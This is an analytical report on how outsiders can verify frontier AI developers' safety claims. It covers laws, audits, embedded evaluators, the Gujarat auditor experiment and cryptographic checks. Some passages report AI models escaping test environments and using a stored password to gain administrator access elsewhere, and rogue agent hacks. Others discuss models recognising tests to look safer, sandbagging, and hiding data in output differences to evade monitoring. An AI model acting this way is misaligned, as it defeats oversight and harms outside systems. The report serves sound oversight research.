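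| RAISE Act | The company, on similar topics | The company | Similar reports, with notice of incidents within 72 hours |
| EU Code | Independent experts wrote the code; each company writes its own framework under it | The company, which sends its framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office | Since August 2026, further documents and access to a model for the Commission's own evaluation |

SB 53 forbids materially false statements about whether a company follows its framework, which makes publishing a claim riskier than before. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to US$1 million per violation. But the law does not provide for inspectors to compare a company's reports with its records. It also requires model reports only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

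The EU has the strongest powers. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and does not have to accept the company's own tests. These powers are a few months old, so there is little evidence yet of how the Commission will use them. Much of what companies send to the AI Office is confidential, so the public may learn no more than before.

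A law that lets companies write the standard can encourage them to write an easy one. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for it. According to Gallagher, the framework is much thinner than the company's voluntary policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its levels of risk. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with it. Mowshowitz concludes more generally that a developer can submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". Vague legal duties may have an advantage, since the technology changes quickly and a detailed statute could soon be out of date. This supports having independent experts write the details, as the EU did with its code, but not necessarily leaving them to the companies.

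### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several voluntary steps by Anthropic alongside his proposals for legislation. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by then. After training each model that advances the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using that model for research to develop later ones.

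It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and was moving over 100 more employees to safety projects, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. To confirm all this, an outsider would need a good deal of internal evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining was due to start in November | A schedule from before the decision to delay | Anthropic wrote the schedule and holds it |
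| Pretraining will not start before January | Job logs from every large group of chips | Someone must define when a trial run becomes pretraining |
| The reason is safety and security | Records of the decision, chip deliveries and data preparation | A delay for technical reasons would look the same |
| New frontier models wait 14 days | The date training ended and a log of every job that used the model | Anthropic decides which models and jobs count |
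| More than 100 employees are moving | Staff lists and a record of their work before and after | A new job title may not mean new work |
| Anthropic fixed 18,000 security issues | The list of issues, with the severity of each | Trivial and serious issues count the same |

The 14-day rule is the hardest to check. If a model finished training on 1 March, Anthropic could use it for safety research at once but not for capability research until 15 March. The chips would be busy in either case, so an outsider could not check compliance from electricity use and would have to know the purpose of each job. Some work serves both purposes, such as a method for finding mistakes in a model's reasoning, which could make the model both safer and more capable. Anthropic counted such mixed work as capability research in its compute figures, and the rule would be stricter if it did the same here. The wait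 also begins only when training ends, so the terms would need to specify whether researchers may use a nearly finished version before then.

### The critics' case

Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer who uses Anthropic's products, argues that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough to end the delay. The blog adds that the essay names no one to check the 14 days or log which jobs used the new model. It cites Amodei's own statement that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" as an argument against the rule.

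These objections are sound, but they concern whether outsiders can check the claims, not whether the claims are true. The blog's author also suggests that Anthropic's warnings about AI keep coinciding with product launches and fundraising. This is weaker evidence, because Anthropic released products and raised money so often in 2026 that almost any announcement would have fallen near one or the other. The author also concedes that nobody can prove the timing was deliberate.

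Outsiders also can't learn much from the share price about whether the delay was real and costly. If investors had sold on the news, that would have suggested they thought it was. Instead the shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but a major index was adding the stock at the same time, which forced some funds to buy it.

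Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, a step the White House accord of September 2026 also encouraged. Unlike readers of the announcement, these evaluators could look at the schedule and the logs if Anthropic gave them access.

### Does securities law make the claims believable?

Anthropic had disclosed a delay before the essay appeared. Its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, became public on 26 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the prospectus listed among the risks to investors that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to improve protection against theft. This is probably the delay described in the essay, although the essay also gives better alignment as a reason.

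Under US securities law, people who bought shares in the offering can sue Anthropic over a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The offering raised US$81 billion, so the possible damages far exceed SB 53's penalty of US$1 million. A lawsuit could also force Anthropic to hand over its schedules and logs. Even Tech Trenches accepts on these grounds that the company moved something. Many employees would also know if the delay were invented, so the delay very likely happened.

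The law gives readers less assurance about the details, however. "More than a month" is imprecise, and the risk section of a prospectus exists to warn investors, not to record a training schedule. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the same document that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Yet the company had already delayed a training run on its own. Readers could reasonably disagree about what the prospectus committed Anthropic to.

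The 14-day rule came after the prospectus. Anthropic was by then a listed company, so investors could also sue over a falsehood in the essay, but they would have to show that it was deliberate or reckless, which is harder to prove. A promise is also false only if the company doesn't mean it when making it. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and Anthropic could abandon it in March without making the November announcement false.

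Securities law protects investors, whose interests differ from those of the public or of a rival that slows down in return. Suppose Anthropic had secretly started pretraining in November. It would be further ahead than it had claimed, and its shareholders would have lost nothing unless this became known. The public and rivals it had misled would mostly have no claim under securities law.

### Which published claims can stand on their own?

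Outsiders can learn from public reports what a company promised and when, if someone keeps the old versions. They can also find contradictions, such as a test score above the company's own limit. Some claims they can test on the product itself, for example by checking whether an AI-generated image carries the promised watermark, much as the West Virginia team tested cars that anyone could buy.

Outsiders can trust a developer's admissions of failure more than its reassurances, because a company has little reason to invent failures. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had escaped their test environments and reached outside computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. But NDTV describes these failures as previously undisclosed, so anyone who had relied on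 Anthropic's earlier public reports would have had an incomplete list.

Timing is also a problem, because the public may learn of an event only when the developer chooses to disclose it. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports one such case. Anthropic revealed in September that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, and the public had not known about the pause until then.

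Published statements cannot show that a list of incidents is complete, that a practice is absent, or that an internal event happened on a certain date. A company could make its claims about dates easier to check by publishing a digital fingerprint of each training schedule when it adopts the schedule. If it later announced a delay, it would release the old schedule, and anyone could confirm that the fingerprint matched. It would have to number the fingerprints and eventually release every schedule, because otherwise it could prepare several and reveal only the most convenient one. A matching fingerprint would prove that the company had written the schedule by the time it published the fingerprint, but not that it intended to follow it. Someone would still have to see the company's logs to find out what its chips were doing at a given time.

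## Does giving auditors access to the company solve the problem?

An auditor with access to the company could read those logs, but B would then have to trust the auditor instead of A. This helps only if the auditor has less reason than A to misreport the result. In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays its own auditor, who has to please the company to keep the work.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

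Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to hire an outside audit firm to measure their emissions in three seasons each year. The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

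Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put a random half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
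- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

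If the colleges chose each reading to repeat independently of the others, an auditor who falsified ten readings had an 89 per cent chance that at least one of them would be repeated. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories under the old rules, without warning those auditors. This gave the researchers an independent measurement for both groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
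|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where a false reading attracts little attention. Under the old rules, auditors found 7 per cent of factories above the particle limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent.

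In the second year, 15 firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firm was noticeably less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new rules. The difference between the schemes was therefore not simply due to more honest auditors joining the new one.

The factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations below those of factories under the old rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty factories among those under the old rules account for part of this gap, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

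Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, probably because they had the most to fear from better information. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

### Which of the four changes mattered?

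We can't tell from the experiment, because every factory under the new rules got all the changes together. Accuracy pay is a partial exception, since it began a year after the rest. Reported pollution under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began, which suggests that accuracy pay made auditors more truthful. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have caused the rise.

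Duflo and colleagues suspect that each part depends on the others. If nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and keep lying. If factories can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency will bring in business even when someone repeats the readings. They also caution that the experiment lasted only two years, and that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

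Under the old rules, rotation was compulsory and auditors had to be certified and could lose their licences, but they still misreported 29 per cent of readings.

### Four levels of assurance for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts with access to confidential information verify AI developers' safety and security claims. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that already assess AI models. They stand to gain from more demand for audits, but they also know the practical obstacles better than most.

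The proposal is to audit whole companies, because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead people about its developer. Suppose A's auditor tests the chatbot that A sells, with its safety filters on, and finds it harmless. A may also have an internal version without filters that can change A's own code, and the auditor has learned nothing about that version. Even the finding about the chatbot may be out of date within weeks if A gives the chatbot a new tool or relaxes a filter.

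To tell readers how much an audit can support, Brundage and colleagues define four AI assurance levels:

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | Example of a conclusion | What could escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; US$300,000–600,000 | Tests on several versions of one system; some internal documents | No evidence that this system can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice |
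| 2, moderate | Months; US$1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, compute records, interviews across the company | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its rules for this release | Undisclosed training runs; problems in areas outside the sample |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed threshold | Deception that also compromises the monitoring equipment |
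| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records from the hardware, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | The company kept to the agreed restrictions, even if it tried hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of |

Checking A's promise to keep every run below 10²⁶ FLOP requires level 3. At level 2, an auditor could confirm that the figures it sampled are correct, but not that A's list of runs is complete. Confirming that the list is complete takes a multi-year engagement instead of a visit of a few months.

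When the proposal appeared in January 2026, nobody had gone beyond level 1. Most evaluators could use a model only as a customer does. According to Brundage and colleagues, one of the first level 1 audits was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models could sabotage people's work. For the review, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

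The paper recommends level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Level 2 was supposed to become feasible by mid-2026. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the US administration's new term for AI). The accord has four layers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

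The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The White House said the companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

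Oddly, the auditor arrives a month before the standards it is supposed to check. Each company also writes its own standards, at least until the signatories agree on common ones, which they have promised to discuss at regular meetings.

Hiring an auditor is the weakest kind of process indicator. A company that signs a contract on 31 December has met its commitment even if the auditor does little afterwards, and Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord also sets no minimum depth for the audit, so a company that buys a three-week test of a single model and one that opens all its training logs would both have an external auditor. No rule prevents a company from hiring the most accommodating firm or paying it directly. The auditor's reports go to the board committee and need not be published.

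The government may still add some of what is missing. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, suggested in an interview that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement, though this is so far only an idea.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

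Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to go further by admitting *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Amodei made the pledge for Anthropic on 12 September, in the essay that called for a slowdown, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider can, so regulators station examiners in its offices to spot dangerous behaviour early. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One major difference is that bank examiners work for an authority with legal powers, and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

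Six METR employees moved into Anthropic in October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have desks, company equipment and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The evaluators don't have access to a few things, such as customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and model architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

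METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can't veto them and can only require METR to redact passages in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. If METR thinks Anthropic has required too many redactions, it may say so publicly without revealing the redacted content.

According to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Readers therefore learn little from the label "independent evaluator" unless they also know the evaluator's tier.

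OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators receive what OpenAI thinks each assessment needs, which can include unfinished models, source code, training data and conversations with researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but points out that this access is less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. With employee-level access, an evaluator could come across a problem that nobody thought to put in the terms of reference.

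Apollo's agreement is the most specific. A team of six will spend four months assessing four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would notice the reasoning behind such behaviour. The third will probably be the hardest to support, because it requires showing that no attempt was missed. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

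### What have evaluators found so far?

Apollo's two reports are still to come, but METR's earlier reviews give some idea of what an evaluator will say about the company that hosts it. In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, followed by a revised version in March. METR (2026) reviewed both versions and published its opinion of each, with an appendix on what changed between the two reviews.

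A second review was harsher. In May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report, on the risk that AI would greatly accelerate AI research, did not adequately support its own conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty people have in judging such effects accurately.

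In both cases METR was responding to an argument that Anthropic had written. METR has since published its own assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. This change of role matters because an evaluator who only reviews a company's reports also accepts the company's choice of questions.

### Can an evaluator stay independent of its host?

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may come to see its problems as the staff do, and those who want to be invited back have a motive to be gentle. METR's record is some evidence against this worry, since it published an adverse finding in May and Anthropic had given it more access by October. But this is one evaluator and one company, and Anthropic was under public pressure to open up at the time. An evaluator could also soften its findings without outsiders noticing, so seeing no sign of this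 is only weak evidence that it isn't happening.

Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, has financial ties to the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and that the two have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but a critical report could still harm a venture in which it has a stake. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, which avoids this problem as long as their donors keep funding them.

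Auditors' dependence on the company for access is harder to deal with than bias. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute spent six hours attacking the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a way past all of them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not test the final version properly, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. The institute is a government body with a large technical staff, and it still needed the company's help to finish the job.

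The company also influences what its employees tell the evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. In the CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), one of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. That fear would make access to the company much less useful to auditors, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

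Brundage and colleagues borrow a rule from financial auditing. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion and report it. But a refusal is poor evidence of a violation, as the arms inspectors' experience in Iraq showed. A fairer rule would have the auditor lower the level of assurance and state which question it could not answer. This gives the company a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't help if the company ends the contract or conceals something so well that the auditor never thinks to ask about it.

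### Six people and a great many documents

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. In his experience, small audit teams find real problems only in the areas they have time to reach.

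Sampling arithmetic suggests he is partly right. If Anthropic produced 10,000 relevant records a week and the six evaluators could examine a random 300, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of noticing a problem that left traces in 100 records, but only a 3 per cent chance if it left a trace in a single record. Automated searches would help, provided the evaluators control them and the company cannot predict them.

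More evaluators are hard to find. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on this kind of assessment. They put Apollo's staff at 15 to 20, which would make its team of six at OpenAI about a third of the organisation. They suggest that specialists team up with big professional firms, which can supply people quickly. But these firms are also the most likely to have other business with AI developers, as Accenture does, so the industry may have to accept either less independent auditors or too few of them.

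Confidentiality rules limit what even a large team could tell the public. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. This protects OpenAI from rumours and gives Apollo a reason to look for better evidence, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of a report if Apollo cannot find other evidence for it. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, which is more than the reader of an ordinary safety report would learn.

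METR has no access to Anthropic's model architecture, which raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic has good reason to keep its designs from competitors, and METR already separates the embedded team from its other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on different projects. If an important conclusion depended on the architecture, METR could report that it lacked this information but might be unable to get it.

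### How far do the AI arrangements resemble Gujarat?

| What the experiment changed | External auditors under the accord | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw picked the auditor | The company picks | The company picks |
| A central pool paid | No rule | Anthropic pays Accenture; some non-profits may use their own money |
| Colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings | No rule | OpenAI's four evaluators each have a separate focus |
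| Accurate auditors earned more | No rule | Reputation is the main reward |

The accord's auditors are chosen and paid in a way closer to Gujarat's old rules than to its new ones. Unlike the Gujarat auditors, the embedded evaluators can stay for months, and the best-placed of them can publish. Leniency could bring a pollution auditor more business under the old rules, but it puts an evaluator's public reputation at risk. Nobody has tested whether these differences are enough to replace random assignment and repeat measurements.

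Cost is not the main obstacle to a closer imitation. At Brundage and colleagues' rough price, auditing all six signatories at level 2 would cost US$6 million or more a year. Anthropic alone expects to invest at least US$1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. The companies could pay for the audits through a common fund, and a body they do not control could assign the auditors. Brundage and colleagues mention industry levies, insurers and funds run by regulators as possible sources. They don't recommend any of these yet, because little evidence exists beyond a few studies, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

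Other parts of the design are harder to copy. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and a new auditor could measure a chimney's emissions on the first day. Only a few organisations can assess a frontier developer, so a random draw would have few names in it. They also need time to learn the developer's systems, so each assignment would have to last longer than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a client's affairs.

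The repeat measurements also depended on a quantity that two competent people would measure in nearly the same way. FLOP counts and many capability tests meet this condition, and a second team could repeat a random fifth of them. But two honest evaluators may disagree about whether training has rewarded a model for deceiving its developers, because that is a matter of judgement. If their pay depended on agreeing, each would have a reason to report the conclusion they expected the other to reach.

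The factories cleaned up because a regulator could cut off their electricity. An AI company that gets a bad report under the accord has to answer to its own board, and perhaps to customers and the press if the report becomes public.

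## Can a claim about an AI model be checked without handing the model over?

If Anthropic won't show its model architecture even to METR, a rival such as B could expect to see even less. Researchers have therefore proposed technical ways for A to prove claims about a model while keeping the model secret. Most build on one simple cryptographic tool.

### A fingerprint that prevents substitution

A developer can commit to a model or a training schedule without revealing it by publishing a digital fingerprint of the file, called a *cryptographic commitment*. To commit to a model, the developer runs its weights through a standard hash function, which turns a file of any size into a 64-character code, and publishes the code. If the function is sound, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same code or work back from the code to the weights. An auditor who later receives the file can recompute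 the code to check whether the developer has swapped the model.

A can also commit to thousands of records with one code. It computes a code for each record, combines the codes in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until only one code is left. With 1,024 records this takes ten rounds. To show later that a particular record was among them, A reveals that record and ten codes, and the other 1,023 records stay secret.

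The fingerprint proves that A's training log has not changed since A committed to it, but the log could have been false from the start. A could also commit to a harmless model that it never uses. B still benefits, because A has to commit to its account before it learns which part B will check.

### Re-running parts of the training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check training runs. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep a *training transcript* containing the data, the settings and the checkpoints (intermediate versions of the model). Inspectors could later test whether the transcript leads to weights that match the recorded fingerprints.

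Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government using the obvious test, repeating the whole training run, would need as much compute as all the developers combined to check every model. The result would also be unclear, because small rounding differences in the hardware add up, so two runs done honestly end with different weights.

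Over a short stretch of training the differences stay small, so the auditor can load one checkpoint, train on the recorded data up to the next, and compare the result with A's. Suppose A's weights moved a distance of 10 between the two checkpoints, and the auditor's weights end 0.2 away from A's. Hardware noise could easily cause this error of 2 per cent, but it could not cause an error of 60 per cent.

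The auditor has to draw the stretches at random after A has committed to all of them. To have a 90 per cent chance of including a false one, the auditor needs 22 draws if A invented a tenth of the stretches, and 230 if it invented only a hundredth.

A might still construct a false history that passes, for example by choosing a convenient starting point. Choi and colleagues would require the developer to fix the random starting weights and the order of the data in advance. They also found a test that uses less compute because it repeats no training. A language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and an auditor can look for this effect at each checkpoint. In experiments with small models such as GPT-2, their checks used as little as 1.3 per cent of the original compute. They do not claim that the method withstands every forgery, and it requires A to show the auditor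 its data and weights.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested a newer prototype on 2,700 training runs, some honest and others tampered with or invented. It wrongly rejected between 0 and 4.4 per cent of the honest runs. Checking statistics about the training could not distinguish honest runs from invented ones that copied genuine statistics, but re-running random stretches of the training could.

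Re-running random stretches of training took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. But the auditor also has to complete its own training run for comparison, so the whole check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training once. No government or rival would spend that much to check a frontier model. The networks in the test had at most 500,000 parameters, while a model with 13 billion, small by current standards, is at least 26,000 times as large. Re-running random stretches looks more promising at that scale than the comparison run, because the auditor can choose how many to repeat.

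Re-running can confirm that A's transcript produces A's model, and therefore roughly how much compute that run used. It cannot rule out other runs by A. It also requires somewhere A is willing to send its weights and data.

### Testing a model inside a sealed computer

Chip makers already sell hardware that might let one party test another's model without seeing it. *Confidential computing* keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how two parties, A and B, could use it. Both first read the program that will run the test. A then supplies its model and B its questions, both encrypted so that only this program on this chip can open them. The chip releases a result in an agreed form, such as "pass", and signs it with a secret key to confirm that the approved program produced it. This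 is a digital counterpart of the information barriers that engineers have designed for inspecting warheads.

Each party has to keep some information from the other. A could train the model to pass B's questions if it saw them, and B could write questions designed to extract A's secrets if it could read every answer.

The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential computing for safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could forge its results. Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer, which would be difficult between the United States and China.

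A and B could instead build a small data centre together, inspect all its hardware and guard it jointly. Such a neutral data centre is central to the proposals of Harack and colleagues, though they list a realistic plan for building one as research still to be done. It would also be a natural place to re-run samples of training.

### Proving a score without showing the weights

A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need to trust a chip maker. The assessed party runs the calculation on its own computers and attaches a short mathematical proof that the result is correct. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the secret inputs.

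*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for language models. A commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so A cannot adjust the model to suit them. A then computes the score and proves that the committed weights produced it. The standard score in this system is the loss, the measure that OpenAI and Anthropic have been debating. In principle, A could therefore prove its model's loss on a fresh text to B without giving B the model.

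For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, producing the proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second. At that speed, a test on a million tokens would take one processor about three days, which is practical. But Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately rather than timing a complete audit, and leading models are much larger. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights, which may score slightly differently from the original.

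Proving how A trained the model takes far more computation than proving the finished model's score. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning, a short additional training of an existing model, takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the same ratio, a 30-day training run would take about 82 years to prove on the same hardware. With current methods, a claim about training therefore has to rest on samples, although a mathematical proof can support a claim about a finished model's score.

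### Is the tested model the one in use?

A could pass every test honestly with one model and then serve customers with another. Scher and Thiergart suggest running both the evaluation and the everyday service in protected hardware, which could confirm that both use the same code and weights. Every chip that serves customers would need this protection, and A would have to keep it switched on.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the data centre's traffic instead. A device on the centre's outside connections would record a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves, while A kept the originals. B could later pick fingerprints at random, and A would send the matching questions and answers to a secure facility, which would rerun the questions on the committed model and compare the answers. If 0.1 per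 cent of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

The design does not require a processor that both sides trust. Splitters in the optical cables give each side its own copy of the signals, so A can confirm that B receives only fingerprints. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated parts of the system in software at about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They expect existing network equipment to reach that speed, but nobody has built the device.

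Rounding also creates a harder problem, because the same model may not give exactly the same answer twice. The checkers would have to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest developer could hide information in them. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a large model in under three days. Some developers can now make their models' answers exactly reproducible, which would largely remove the problem.

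The device would also miss work that stays inside the data centre. If A used a secret model there for its own research, little of that activity would cross the boundary.

### When a model recognises the test

Even if A proves that B tested the right model, the score may be misleading, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real cases, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well on those. A thousand tests would produce about 2 failures instead of 20. A zero-knowledge proof would still certify the lower figure, because the model did give those answers.

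Current models can recognise at least some tests, as Fable 5.2 did in the audit Kaplan cited. A model's written reasoning may not reveal whether it has recognised a test, given what Kaplan conceded about Claude Mythos 5.1's control over its own written reasoning.

A model can also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*. If a commitment limits capability, sandbagging would help A even if A had not intended it. Harack and colleagues list it among the open challenges in evaluating models.

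Knowing how A trained the model would help, because an auditor who has seen the training data can aim tests at the abilities it was likely to produce, as Choi and colleagues suggest. B could also test the model on requests that real users had sent, if A had kept them and B could check their fingerprints. These would be harder to tell from ordinary work than questions written for a test, but a sample of them would rarely include the unusual situations in which the most dangerous behaviour might appear.

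### Did the chips have time for something else?

A could avoid all these checks by training a model it never declares. Compute accounting, like a nuclear material balance, could reveal the undeclared computation, but only if B can estimate how much computation the chips did.

Suppose A has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and they run for 30 days at 40 per cent of full speed. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is

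10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If A declares one run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2.4 × 10²⁴ remain to be explained. But B may not know the 40 per cent, called the *utilisation*, very precisely:

| Utilisation | Estimated total (10²⁴ FLOP) | Left to explain (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 8.0 | almost nothing |
| 35% | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| 45% | 11.7 | 3.7 |

An error of five percentage points in utilisation changes the total by an eighth but the remainder by more than half. This relative error in the remainder grows as A declares more of its work, because the remainder is then a small difference between two large numbers.

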